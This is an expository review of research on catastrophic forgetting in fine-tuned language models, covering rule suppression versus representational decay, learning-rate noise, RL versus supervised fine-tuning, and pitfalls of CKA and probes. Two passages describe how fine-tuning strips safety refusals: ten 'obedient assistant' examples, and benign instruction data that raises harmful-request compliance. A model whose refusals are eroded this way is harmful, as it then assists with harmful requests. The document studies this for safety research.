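The kept rules expand A to D E and then to x y y z. With the deleted rule for D, the same D E becomes z z y z. All the rules together produce 24 sequences, because there are three starting symbols, each followed by three choices between two rules. The kept rules produce only three sequences.

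Luo and colleagues' main grammar had four levels, 24 symbols per level and six rules per symbol, and it produced sequences of 16 tokens. They trained a small transformer, the usual architecture for language models, to predict the next token. After a million steps, they deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and continued training on sequences made with the rest. This reduced the number of possible sequences from about 11 trillion to 344 million. They generated every batch afresh so that the model could not rely on memorised examples, and they repeated the experiment with four networks, each with its own grammar.

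### Three measures

The first measure is how often a symbol in the model's generated text uses a deleted rule. To calculate it, Luo and colleagues had the model generate sequences and parsed them with the full grammar. Before fine-tuning, the rate is one half.

The second measure compares the model's representations of two sequences that differ by one synonym, such as x y y z and z z y z:

q = (1/d) · E[ ĥ(x) · ĥ(x′) ]

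Here x is a sequence made with kept rules, x′ is the same sequence with one deleted synonym swapped in, and ĥ holds the d activations of the final layer, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the model treats the synonyms alike, q is close to 1. Pretraining produces this result because, as Cagnetta and colleagues had found, deep networks learn such grammars by building representations that stay the same when one synonym replaces another. To get a lower reference value, Luo and colleagues swapped in a symbol that was not a synonym.

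The third measure is prediction loss with deleted rules in the context. The model reads a sequence that uses deleted rules everywhere except in the chain of symbols above the last token, then predicts that token. In the tiny grammar, a model that still reads z z as D can expect y z to follow, just as it would after x y, while a model that no longer recognizes z z can only guess.

### What changed first

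The rate of deleted rules fell from one half to near zero at every level, starting with the lowest. Meanwhile q stayed close to 1. The loss with deleted rules in the context decreased at first, then stayed near the lowest value any model could achieve. The deleted rules were suppressed rather than overwritten, since for most of this period the model hardly ever wrote them but still interpreted them about as well as kept rules.

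It took orders of magnitude more steps for q to drop towards the value for a different symbol. The loss when the context contained deleted rules began to rise at about the same time. Suppression had moved up the grammar level by level, but the representations of the three levels that Luo and colleagues measured started to decay at almost the same time.

In another test, the model received the first half of a sequence from the full grammar and wrote the second half. Between the two stages, the second half usually fitted the first and used almost only kept rules, even when the first half contained deleted rules. Much later, the two halves often failed to fit together, but almost only when the first half contained deleted rules.

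The late decay could still be partly due to probes missing information that remains in the activations. Luo and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict a symbol from the activations, using only kept rules, and then tested them on deleted ones. The read-out that Islam and colleagues applied to stylized pictures had the same limitation. A low score shows that the model no longer represents a deleted rule the way it represents the rule's synonyms, but a probe trained on deleted rules might still recover the symbol. The model's failures on the second halves do show that it could no longer use the information.

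### Why suppression is fast

Luo and colleagues relate the speed of suppression to how much the right answers change. In a simplified model with fixed features and a trainable output layer, the first step of fine-tuning changes the score of token y after context x in proportion to

p_new(y | x) − p_old(y | x)

where p_old is the token's probability under the full grammar and p_new its probability under the kept rules. For two neighbouring tokens with the same parent, a typical kept continuation rises from a probability of 1/6 to 1/3, and a deleted one falls from 1/6 to 0. A rule higher in the tree affects the next token less, because several lower rules come between them. With m rules per symbol, k of them kept, and v symbols per level, the typical change for a rule at level ℓ is

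√(1 − (k/m)^ℓ) / (√v · k^(ℓ/2))

If suppression time is inversely proportional to the strength of this signal, it should grow roughly as k^(ℓ/2), which fits the measured curves. With three rules kept, each level would take about 1.7 times as long as the one below it, and the top level 5.2 times as long as the lowest. But this approximation omits the first square root, so it is accurate only when few of the original rules remain. With half of them kept, the full formula gives a ratio of 3.8 between the top and lowest levels.

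The argument strictly applies only to the lowest level. When Luo and colleagues replaced the transformer with a linear approximation around its pretrained weights, suppression at the lowest level began at the same time as in the real network, but suppression at higher levels took longer. Some change in the features must therefore speed up suppression at the higher levels, even though synonyms keep nearly the same representation. It is an open question why the simple rule still predicts the timing at those levels.

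### Why the representations decay slowly

The slow stage seems to come from noise. Each batch is a random sample, so its gradient differs from the average gradient. Adam, the algorithm on which AdamW is based, likewise moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. If a weight's gradient keeps the same sign, the weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If the signs are random, most of the steps cancel and the weight moves only about η√t. The time to move a distance c is therefore

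t = c/η for a steady gradient, and t = (c/η)² for noise.

Suppose c is 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a steady gradient covers the distance in 100 steps, while noise takes 10,000. At 0.00001, the gradient takes 1,000 steps and noise takes 1,000,000. Lowering the learning rate tenfold therefore delays changes from a steady gradient by a factor of 10 and changes from noise by a factor of 100.

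Luo and colleagues tested this with three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest. The curves for the rate of deleted rules coincided when plotted against ηt, as they should if a steady gradient causes suppression. The curves for q coincided when plotted against η²t, as they should if noise causes the decay. Late in training, the distance between the current and pretrained weights also grew roughly as the square root of the number of steps.

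Earlier theory had found similar drift in networks that had finished learning. Li, Wang and Arora (2021) proved in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* that after SGD with a small learning rate η reaches a surface of equally good solutions, it drifts along that surface over a number of steps proportional to 1/η². Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) showed in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* that noise can change hidden representations while performance stays stable, and that an input's representation drifts more slowly the more often the input occurs. Deleted rules never occur in the fine-tuning data, so their representations should drift fastest.

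A deleted rule can leave its tokens in the new data, which explains the apparent conflict with the simple network of Masip and colleagues, where a feature absent from the new data stays where it was. In the tiny grammar, the pair z z disappears but the token z remains common, so training keeps changing weights that the model also uses to process z z.

### Separating noise from continued suppression

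Ordinary training keeps lowering the probability of a deleted continuation even when it is already tiny, which might itself degrade the representations. To test this, Luo and colleagues changed the loss to ignore any wrong token whose score was more than 8 units below the highest score (less than 1/2,900 as likely as the top token). The rate of deleted rules then stopped falling at a small value, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression was not the cause. Because the test doesn't remove every other steady gradient, the case for noise depends mainly on the learning-rate results.

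Two ways of controlling the weights changed the slow stage without affecting early suppression. At each step, one moved every weight a small fraction of the way back to its pretrained value θ₀, and the other, weight decay, moved it towards zero:

θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ) or θ ← θ − ηλθ

Weight decay and the pull towards the old weights each act over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay or pull. For η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. Weight decay made the representations disappear sooner whenever 1/(ηλ) was shorter than the time noise would have taken to erase them. A strong enough pull towards the old weights preserved the representations, keeping probe accuracy close to 100% for the whole run, but even the strongest pull did not bring the deleted rules back into the model's writing.

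Replay can have a similarly uneven effect. In *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025), a small store of old examples kept features separable, but keeping the outputs correct usually required a much larger one.

### Learning rate at equal progress

A lower learning rate also requires more steps to learn the new task, so a fair comparison holds progress on that task fixed. If ηt has to reach the same value, the drift from noise, η√t, shrinks only with the square root of η. A tenfold lower rate with ten times as many steps would then reduce this drift by a factor of about 3.2, not 10.

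In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison with small models trained on English and then on Spanish until all reached the same Spanish loss. Lower learning rates caused less forgetting of English, but with diminishing returns. Once the rate was low enough, halving it only doubled the number of steps. Some forgetting remained however low the rate was, which suggests that it came from the average gradient. Lack of capacity also contributed, since small models that had trained on very large amounts of text could not learn Spanish without losing English.

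In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four language models, each with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. At equal loss on the instruction data, higher learning rates rotated the representations further from their original directions and lowered scores on general tests more. Most of the difference in rotation arose early in fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues explain that a step twice as large rotates the representations about twice as far but reduces the loss by less than twice as much. This explanation doesn't depend on accumulated noise, so a high learning rate can change representations well before slow drift has much effect.

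### Relearning the deleted rules

Luo and colleagues also retrained the model on the full grammar, starting from different points in fine-tuning, and counted the steps until it again used deleted rules 45% of the time. The control was the same network trained on the full grammar from random weights. When retraining began between the two stages, the model relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than the control learned them, and the difference was largest at the top level. When retraining began after the representations had decayed, the model was faster than the control only at the top level and slower at the other three. These results come from a single network.

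The time to relearn began to rise while the probes still scored close to 100%, because fine-tuning was making the deleted rules ever less probable and retraining had to undo this. The effect is clearest at the lowest level. A new network learns the rules at that level in very few steps, so the fine-tuned network was slower than a new one from every starting point, even when its representations were intact. Slow relearning alone therefore does not show that a feature is gone.

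### English, French and Python

In their English-French experiment, Luo and colleagues machine-translated web documents and chose the language of each sentence at random, so a single document mixed both languages. The model had 34 million weights. They compared the model's representation of a French sentence with its representation of the same sentence with the inner words shuffled. The more similar the two representations are, the less the model encodes beyond which words the sentence contains.

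The two representations became more similar after about 100 steps of English-only training, when the model had almost stopped writing French. Those 100 steps covered roughly 3 million tokens, a thousandth of the length of pretraining, so both changes happened early enough to matter in practice. Up to that point, the model could recover its French almost immediately with retraining, but after 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much retraining as a control that had never trained on French. The control learned French faster than a network with random weights, so training on English also helped.

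The order of events was the same when French was the language kept, when Turkish replaced French, and when Luo and colleagues turned off weight decay. But they tested the noise explanation only on the grammar, so the cause of the slow stage in natural language is less certain.

Some traces of earlier training can last. Plantinga and colleagues trained a speech model on German and then on French. Its lowest layers stayed slightly more similar to a German model's than a French-only model's were, and this similarity levelled off after about 15,000 updates on French. When they replaced those layers with the same layers from a French-only model, the advantage in relearning German shrank. Low-level sound features may last because French also uses many of them, whereas a language model doesn't need the French it learned earlier to predict English-only text.

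The results for larger models are limited. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the 0.5-billion-weight and 1.5-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model for writing code, on Python files converted to a single style. The files in one run used only four-space indentation, and those in another used only the newest of three ways to insert values into text. Suppression came before representational change in only some cases. The runs lasted 30,000 steps, which may have been too few for the representations to change, although that change began after about 100 steps in the bilingual model.

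### Abilities recovered in earlier experiments

Researchers had been recovering apparently forgotten abilities from language models for several years. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small models to write children's stories and then fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. One fine-tuned model put twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control whose pretraining had included no stories with twists. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the fine-tuned model's share rose to 56% and the control's to 31%. After 300 steps, the shares were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. In a simpler counting task, switching off 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability, which led Jain and colleagues to describe fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around it. Fine-tuning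 with a higher learning rate altered the underlying ability more.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan showed in 2024 that a different prompt can restore lost abilities, as Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that adding meaningless text to the end of a prompt recovered most of the answers that models seemed to have forgotten. In the grammar experiment, however, contexts containing deleted rules did not make the model write those rules again, so a prompt's failure to restore an ability is weak evidence that a representation is gone.

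In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. To check whether the model still had the facts, they retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, whose answers it could not have learned during retraining. Even when retrained from the end of the new training, the model scored about 96% on this test. They conclude that it had kept the facts but lost what they call task alignment, the ability to apply its knowledge to the task. Freezing the bottom layers raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%.

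Their safety example is less conclusive. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an obedient assistant cut its rate of resisting harmful requests from 100% to zero, and fine-tuning it on ten examples of refusals then raised the rate to about 99%. A model without earlier safety training might also learn to refuse from ten examples, so it would have to be tested to show how much of the increase came from recovering the earlier training.

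Luo and colleagues suggest that models in such experiments are between the two stages, with their behaviour changed but their representations largely intact. The learning rates are consistent with this. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned at an initial rate of 0.000005, a twelfth of the rate in the English-French experiment. If noise drives the decay in both cases, the lower rate alone would make it 144 times slower, although the models and data also differ.

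### New facts instead of fewer rules

In Luo and colleagues' main experiments, the new data are always a subset of the old, whereas most supervised and reinforcement-learning fine-tuning also teaches something new. In a supplementary test, they replaced all the rules at one level with newly drawn ones. The model first fell back on the rules below that level, then gradually learned the new rules and how to use the levels above them. The measurements in this test tracked the new grammar, so they don't show how long the old representations lasted.

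Palit and colleagues trained a model on facts about invented people. The answers in one set of facts, A, came from one list, such as a group of cities, and the answers in another set, B, came from a different list. They then trained the model only on facts about new people, with answers from B's list. Recall of set A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly returned as the model learned them, even though set A never reappeared in training, and later declined slowly.

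Questions about different people's home towns have nearly the same wording, so a step that pushes the new answers towards B's cities pushes the answers to the old questions the same way. In a simplified model, the representation of every old fact initially changes at the rate

dh/dt = −α · δ

where α is the part that all questions have in common and δ is the average gradient on the new facts. Because all the old facts move together, the differences between them survive. When Palit and colleagues subtracted this common shift from a transformer's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

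The recovery depends on normalization, which limits the total size of a representation, so a large shared shift leaves less room for the differences between facts. This does no harm while the model's answers about the new people are still guesses, but it interferes once the model has learned about them individually, so training reverses the shift.

The same team then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on new facts and tracked how well it recalled facts it already knew. Removing the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. Without this edit, recall of the old facts recovered only when the new facts paired invented people with random answers. When the new facts concerned real products, whose type hints at the manufacturer, recall of the old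 facts kept declining even after the model had learned all the new ones. Training never reversed the shared shift because it continued to help with the new answers.

The slow decline in these experiments may not have the same cause as in the grammar. Palit and colleagues attribute it to changes specific to each fact, which gradually shift the model's answers about old facts towards those for similar new ones. This shift comes from the new data's gradient, not just from the randomness of the batches. To the extent that it is steady, a tenfold lower learning rate would delay the decline by a factor closer to 10 than to 100.

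## Language models whose representations move more or less during fine-tuning

Training on English alone changed the representations of French in Luo and colleagues' bilingual model, even though the task did not require it. Other tasks may be impossible to learn properly without such a change, because the old representation lacks something the task needs. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied this difference in small transformers whose ideal representation was known to be a map.

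### Learning a map of 5,175 cities

The models were trained on statements from seven kinds of geometric task, such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which identified each city only by a string of characters and never gave its coordinates. To predict such statements well, a model has to infer where the cities lie relative to one another. Yang and Park found maps of the cities, of varying quality, in the fifth of the models' six layers.

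They pretrained 278 models that differed only in random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, which was to find the angle between the line from one city to a second and the line from a third to a fourth. An answer within 10 degrees counted as correct. In the fine-tuning data, the four cities in a question were either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the test questions mixed the two groups. A model with a separate map for each group can therefore learn to answer the fine-tuning questions but not the test questions.

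The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, yet the models' best test accuracy during fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Yang and Park counted only scores above 0.205 as generalization, and 216 of the 278 models did not exceed that threshold. Most of those 216 had still learned to answer the kind of question they trained on, where the median accuracy of all 278 models was 0.89. The pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed, explaining 74% of the variance in a random sample of 43 models with ten fine-tuning runs each.

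The models that generalized best tended to be those whose weights changed least during fine-tuning. The correlation between weight change and test accuracy was −0.40, so weight change accounts for only about 16% of the variation in accuracy. The difference arose in the layers that build the map, up to the fifth, where the better models' weights changed 5–15% less than those of typical models. This doesn't show that smaller changes help a model generalize, because a model with a poor map may need larger changes to fit the same questions.

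Two interventions give stronger evidence that the map matters. In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park fed the true coordinates into the network during both stages of training, which raised test accuracy from 0.17 to 0.90. Feeding in the coordinates of the wrong cities left it at 0.17. They also trained two poor models to reproduce the fifth-layer activations of one of the best models, which raised the poor models' test accuracy from below 0.10 to about 0.28. Training them to reproduce that model's outputs instead had no such effect.

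Fine-tuning did not easily join maps that a model had learned separately. Some models were pretrained without any statement linking the Americas to the rest of the world. When Yang and Park later trained such models on the missing statements, the maps of the two regions blurred into each other without merging, and none of 25 runs generalized on the angle task.

### Penalizing changes to the map

Yang and Park next made it costly for fine-tuning to change the map. They added a penalty to the error on the new task:

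L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ · (1/N) Σₓ ‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_ref)‖²

Here h₅ denotes the activations of the fifth layer, N is the number of inputs x, and θ_ref is an earlier set of the model's weights. The penalty discourages any lasting change in the representation if θ_ref stays at the pretrained weights, but only limits how fast the representation can change if the researcher regularly resets θ_ref to the current weights. Shafahi and colleagues used a similar penalty to preserve adversarial robustness.

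With the resetting version, the models with poor maps could no longer fit the new task. Accuracy on the familiar kind of question now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and the models that did well on it mostly also did well on the mixed questions. The penalty therefore made it possible to separate the models that generalized from the others quite reliably, using a cutoff of 0.70 on the familiar questions. This was impossible before, when nearly every model scored close to 0.89.

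Yang and Park tried the fixed version of the penalty on four models. One belonged to the top group of three, which had reached at least 0.40 on the mixed questions, but it finished ordinary fine-tuning at 0.23 or lower. With the penalty, this model and one from the borderline group finished at 0.30 to 0.40. The other two, from the lowest group, stayed near chance. A penalty can also be too strong. In another comparison, two models from the second-best group finished at 0.25 to 0.27 without a penalty and 0.31 to 0.35 with the resetting version, but a strong fixed penalty left both scoring below their original group.

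Only the model from the top group forgot less of the old tasks. Its error in estimating distances between cities, measured after fine-tuning, fell from 435 map units to 183. The error stayed high in the other three models, possibly because the penalty leaves the sixth layer and the output weights free to change. A model could therefore keep its map but lose the ability to use it to answer the old questions. Training a new output layer on the old tasks would test this.

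### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Developers can also limit how much a model changes by choosing a suitable training method. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers that someone else supplied. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares the two methods on a language model with 3 billion weights, using tasks in mathematics, chemistry and software tool use, and on a robot-control model learning to pick up a can.

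The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. They tested the language models' earlier abilities on six unrelated benchmarks, and tested the robot's by having it open and close drawers. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly unchanged, but supervised fine-tuning clearly damaged them. The gap was widest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in the old abilities.

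To explain the gap, the researchers looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best predictor was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new models, measured on questions from the new task. It is the average of log(π₀/π) over the old model's answers, where π₀ and π are the probabilities that the old and new models assign to an answer. It is small if the new model still assigns a fair probability to every answer that the old model was likely to give.

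The closest examination of this used a small network that had learned to classify pictures of clothes and to indicate a digit's parity by answering with any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct, and pretraining had used them equally often. The network was then fine-tuned on digits alone. Supervised data that always gave 0 as the answer for even digits made the network abandon the other four correct answers, while reinforcement learning rewarded any of the five. Across both methods and different labelings, how much the network forgot about clothes followed a single curve when plotted against KL divergence, and that curve explained 96% of the variation. A similar curve explained 71% in the language models.

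The researchers then constructed supervised labels that were always correct but stayed as close as possible to the old network's answers. Training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Ordinary supervised training on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off. The answers a model trains on, rather than the reinforcement learning algorithm itself, therefore seem to protect its old abilities. In the main experiments, much larger outside models had written the supervised answers for mathematics and chemistry.

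Training a model on its own answers tends to keep it close to where it started. Suppose the old model gives probability 0.3 to one correct answer, 0.1 to another and 0.6 to wrong ones. Rewarding correctness removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of the other two, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. Among all distributions that contain only correct answers, this one has the smallest divergence from the old model, log(1/0.4) = 0.92. Training on a supervised dataset that contains only the second answer gives a divergence of log(1/0.1) = 2.30. *RL's Razor* proves a general version of this result under idealized conditions. The example and the proof both use the divergence with π and π₀ exchanged, so it is averaged over the new model's answers. This version predicted forgetting almost as well in the digit experiment (93%).

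Reinforcement learning also changed the representations less than supervised fine-tuning did. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, at similar accuracy on the new task. Similarity was measured with a variant of CKA that compares only each input's nearest neighbours. In the digit experiment, however, the size of the change in activations predicted forgetting poorly, explaining 52–55% of the variation. Models trained with different methods could forget different amounts even when their activations had changed by the same amount.

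### Replications and exceptions in 2026

Later work supports parts of this account. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned language models on school mathematics with settings from gentle to aggressive. The more a model's output distribution diverged from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, the lower the model scored on safety and helpfulness, though larger models lost less. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier and shows that supervised training can cause forgetting even if every label is correct. The labels also favour one style of answer over others with the same meaning, and fitting that preference can shift the boundary between meanings.

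The source of the supervised answers also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works on the training tasks, while supervised fine-tuning strengthens only those the teacher demonstrated. When the demonstrations came from a Qwen3 model, supervised fine-tuning caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model. On one test of difficult science questions, the supervised Qwen3 model outscored the models trained with reinforcement learning.

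*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) provides a counterexample to the KL explanation. It confirms that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning once a model has learned a lot of the new task, but its reinforcement-learning model's outputs had moved further from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. The comparison is less direct than the one in *RL's Razor* because the reinforcement-learning model was trained from the supervised one, so the two had different starting points.

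*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the reward a model loses on an old task can't exceed a limit set by its KL divergence on that task's inputs. The divergence on the new task sets no such limit, but *RL's Razor* uses it because nobody can list all the old tasks of a large language model.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) presents the most serious challenge to the idea that training a model on its own text reduces forgetting. It studies distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities, either on text the student has written or on other text. At equal learning rates, training on the student's own text caused slightly more forgetting in nearly every comparison. Lowering the learning rate had a much larger effect than the choice of text and, under one common form of the training objective, removed most of the forgetting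 with little loss of performance on the new task.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) likewise argues that researchers have overestimated how much supervised fine-tuning makes models forget, because many used one fixed recipe or chose the learning rate only by performance on the new task. *RL's Razor* varied the learning rate but never set it below 0.00001 for its supervised language models. Its finding therefore holds for the settings it tested, but it is uncertain how much of the gap would remain if both methods used the learning rate that best preserves old abilities.

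### Where a model changes and which parts matter

Representations can move a lot during fine-tuning without harming the model. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) follows a language model through seven rounds of training on new tasks. One of the methods compared moved the representations of mathematics questions by 97% of their original size, more than any other method, and also improved the model's predictions of the reference answers the most. These results come from a single training run. CKA, a similarity measure that ignores rotation and overall scale, ranked the methods differently from direct measurement of the movement.

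In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) asked whether the layers that change most during fine-tuning matter most for the new task. They fine-tuned four language models, with 124 million to 7 billion weights, to classify the sentiment of reviews, answer questions about a passage, and translate English into French.

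To find the important parts, they compared a normal input x with a corrupted one x′, for example a film review with "tedious" masked out. A model consists of components, such as attention heads, that pass signals to one another. The importance of a connection is roughly how much the model's preference for the right answer, M, would change if the connection carried the signal from the corrupted input:

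importance = | E[ ∇M · (a(x) − a(x′)) ] |

where a is the signal and ∇M is the sensitivity of M to it. Since this is an approximation, the team also replaced the signals directly. Doing so for the 400 top-ranked connections lowered performance by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for 400 random ones.

The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more evenly and often peaked in other layers. As measured by CKA, the representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. A layer's representations can change a great deal just because its input has changed, even if the layer itself contributes little.

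The importance of connections better predicted which old abilities fine-tuning would harm. Fine-tuning on one task tended to do more harm to a dissimilar task when the two had a larger number of important connections in common. Li, Sen and colleagues tested this by freezing the components that two tasks shared and fine-tuning the rest of the model on one of the tasks. In all nine combinations they report, performance on the other task was between 2% and 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning.

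The freezing test supports their explanation, but the result could also have a simpler one, because freezing any large part of a model limits how much it can change. They don't report a control that froze the same number of randomly chosen components, or how well the partly frozen models learned the new task. If those models learned less, they would probably have forgotten less too.

### Safety training after fine-tuning on harmless data

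Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this behavior even when the new data is harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the fine-tuned models can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, mostly with LoRA. Three of the fine-tuning datasets contained general instructions with answers, and two contained mathematics problems and medical exam questions.

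Before fine-tuning, seven of the eight models complied with between 1% and 7% of the harmful test requests, and the eighth complied with 24%. Compliance rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 fine-tuned versions, nearly always because of training on the general instructions. With LoRA, these instructions typically raised compliance by 15 to 22 points, and the highest compliance rate was 92%. Two models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned in full ended with compliance rates between 41% and 84%. Training on mathematics or medical questions mostly left refusals intact.

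For each original model, the team trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They read the activations at the last token of the request and at the last token before the answer begins. The separation is the difference between the probe's mean scores for the two kinds of request, divided by the scores' standard deviation. The table gives the median separation after fine-tuning as a share of the original, so 1 means no loss.

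| Probe | End of request, refusal weakened | End of request, refusal kept | Before answer, refusal weakened | Before answer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, unchanged probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, probe retrained after fine-tuning | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Harmfulness, unchanged probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Length of the request, unchanged probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

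Using the models' activations at the end of the request, the probe could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests as well as before fine-tuning, even in models that complied with most of the harmful ones. In the models with weakened refusals, these activations had typically moved by about half the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, but this did not make the two kinds harder for the probe to separate.

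Just before the answer, the representations of harmful requests had drifted towards those of harmless ones, and the drift was largest for requests that the model went on to answer. The probe for request length shows that some change at this point is normal, but the decline for harmfulness followed the decline in refusals much more closely. In the LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusals, most of the drift had happened by step 25 of 200, when compliance had risen by less than half of its eventual increase.

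The study therefore shows that fine-tuning suppressed the harmfulness feature rather than overwriting it. The feature is still in the representation of the request but no longer reliably leads to a refusal. This fits the early stage of forgetting that Luo and colleagues describe, in which a model's output changes long before its representations decay. The result is somewhat weaker for requests from other sources, where the probes were less accurate to begin with and lost about a sixth of their separation. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the drift before the answer causes the compliance or only accompanies it.

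The study also doesn't show that everything safety training added has survived. Models can represent harmfulness before any safety training, so the intact feature may come from pretraining. The signal just before the answer is closer to the decision to refuse, and even a retrained probe recovered only two thirds of the original separation there. Running the same probes on each model as it was before safety training would show how much of what remains is due to that training.

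## Testing a robustness claim after fine-tuning

A developer who says that a fine-tuned model is robust because of its pretraining is claiming both that the model is robust and that pretraining is the cause. Accuracy on suitable test data can settle the first claim, but the second requires measurements inside the model and comparisons with other models. CKA and linear probes, the usual tools for measurements inside a model, can each lead to the wrong conclusion.

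### How CKA can mislead

Suppose a layer has two independent features, whose variances across the test inputs are 100 and 1. For independent features, the formula for linear CKA reduces to

CKA = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σᵢ aᵢ² · Σᵢ bᵢ²)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the variances of feature i before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning deletes the weaker feature, the result is

CKA = 100² / (√(100² + 1²) · 100) = 0.99995

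If fine-tuning instead keeps both features and adds a new one with a variance of 1,000, the result is

CKA = (100² + 1²) / (√(100² + 1²) · √(100² + 1² + 1,000²)) ≈ 0.10

The score is nearly perfect when the layer has lost one of its two features and close to zero when it has lost neither. The sums contain squared variances, so a feature with a tenth of another's variance gets a hundredth of the other's weight.

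Features that account for little variance can matter a great deal. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to output two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It got both right on new inputs, yet the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in its last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%. If each property occupied a single direction and the layer held nothing else, deleting the hard one would leave CKA at 0.995. The actual network was very similar, by a measure closely related to CKA, to one trained only on the easy property. A fine-tuned model could likewise be very similar to its control while keeping a low-variance feature that the control lacks.

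Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with those with the least variance. They had to delete 97% of the directions before CKA showed a bigger difference than it shows between two networks trained from different random seeds. By then, a probe's accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) reports a similar test on an image network, in which the threshold averaged 99%.

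Ding and colleagues also compared 100 image networks that differed only in their random seeds. CKA differences between the networks had almost no relation to differences in their accuracy on corrupted pictures, with an average rank correlation of 0.041. The correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.060, for the distance that remains after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible.

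CKA can also fall when nothing important has changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took an image network's activations for 10,000 pictures and moved one class further from the others, without crossing any boundary between classes. CKA with the original activations fell towards zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving just one picture far enough has the same effect. According to their formula, CKA then approaches

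(1/(n − 1)) · (‖x‖² / mean ‖x‖²) · √d

where n is the number of pictures, x is the moved picture's original activations, and d is roughly the number of dimensions over which the activations spread. For a typical picture among 10,000, with d = 9, the limit is 0.0003. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026), strong enough changes to 2% of the data points brought CKA close to zero.

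The number of test inputs also affects the score. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (*Centered Kernel Distance*, 2026) prove that no estimate of CKA is free of bias when both the inputs and the neurons are samples from a larger set. It is therefore safest to compare only CKA scores that come from the same inputs. The distance they analyse has an unbiased estimate, but it too gives most weight to high-variance features. In the example above, the distance is 1,000 times larger after the harmless addition than after the deletion.

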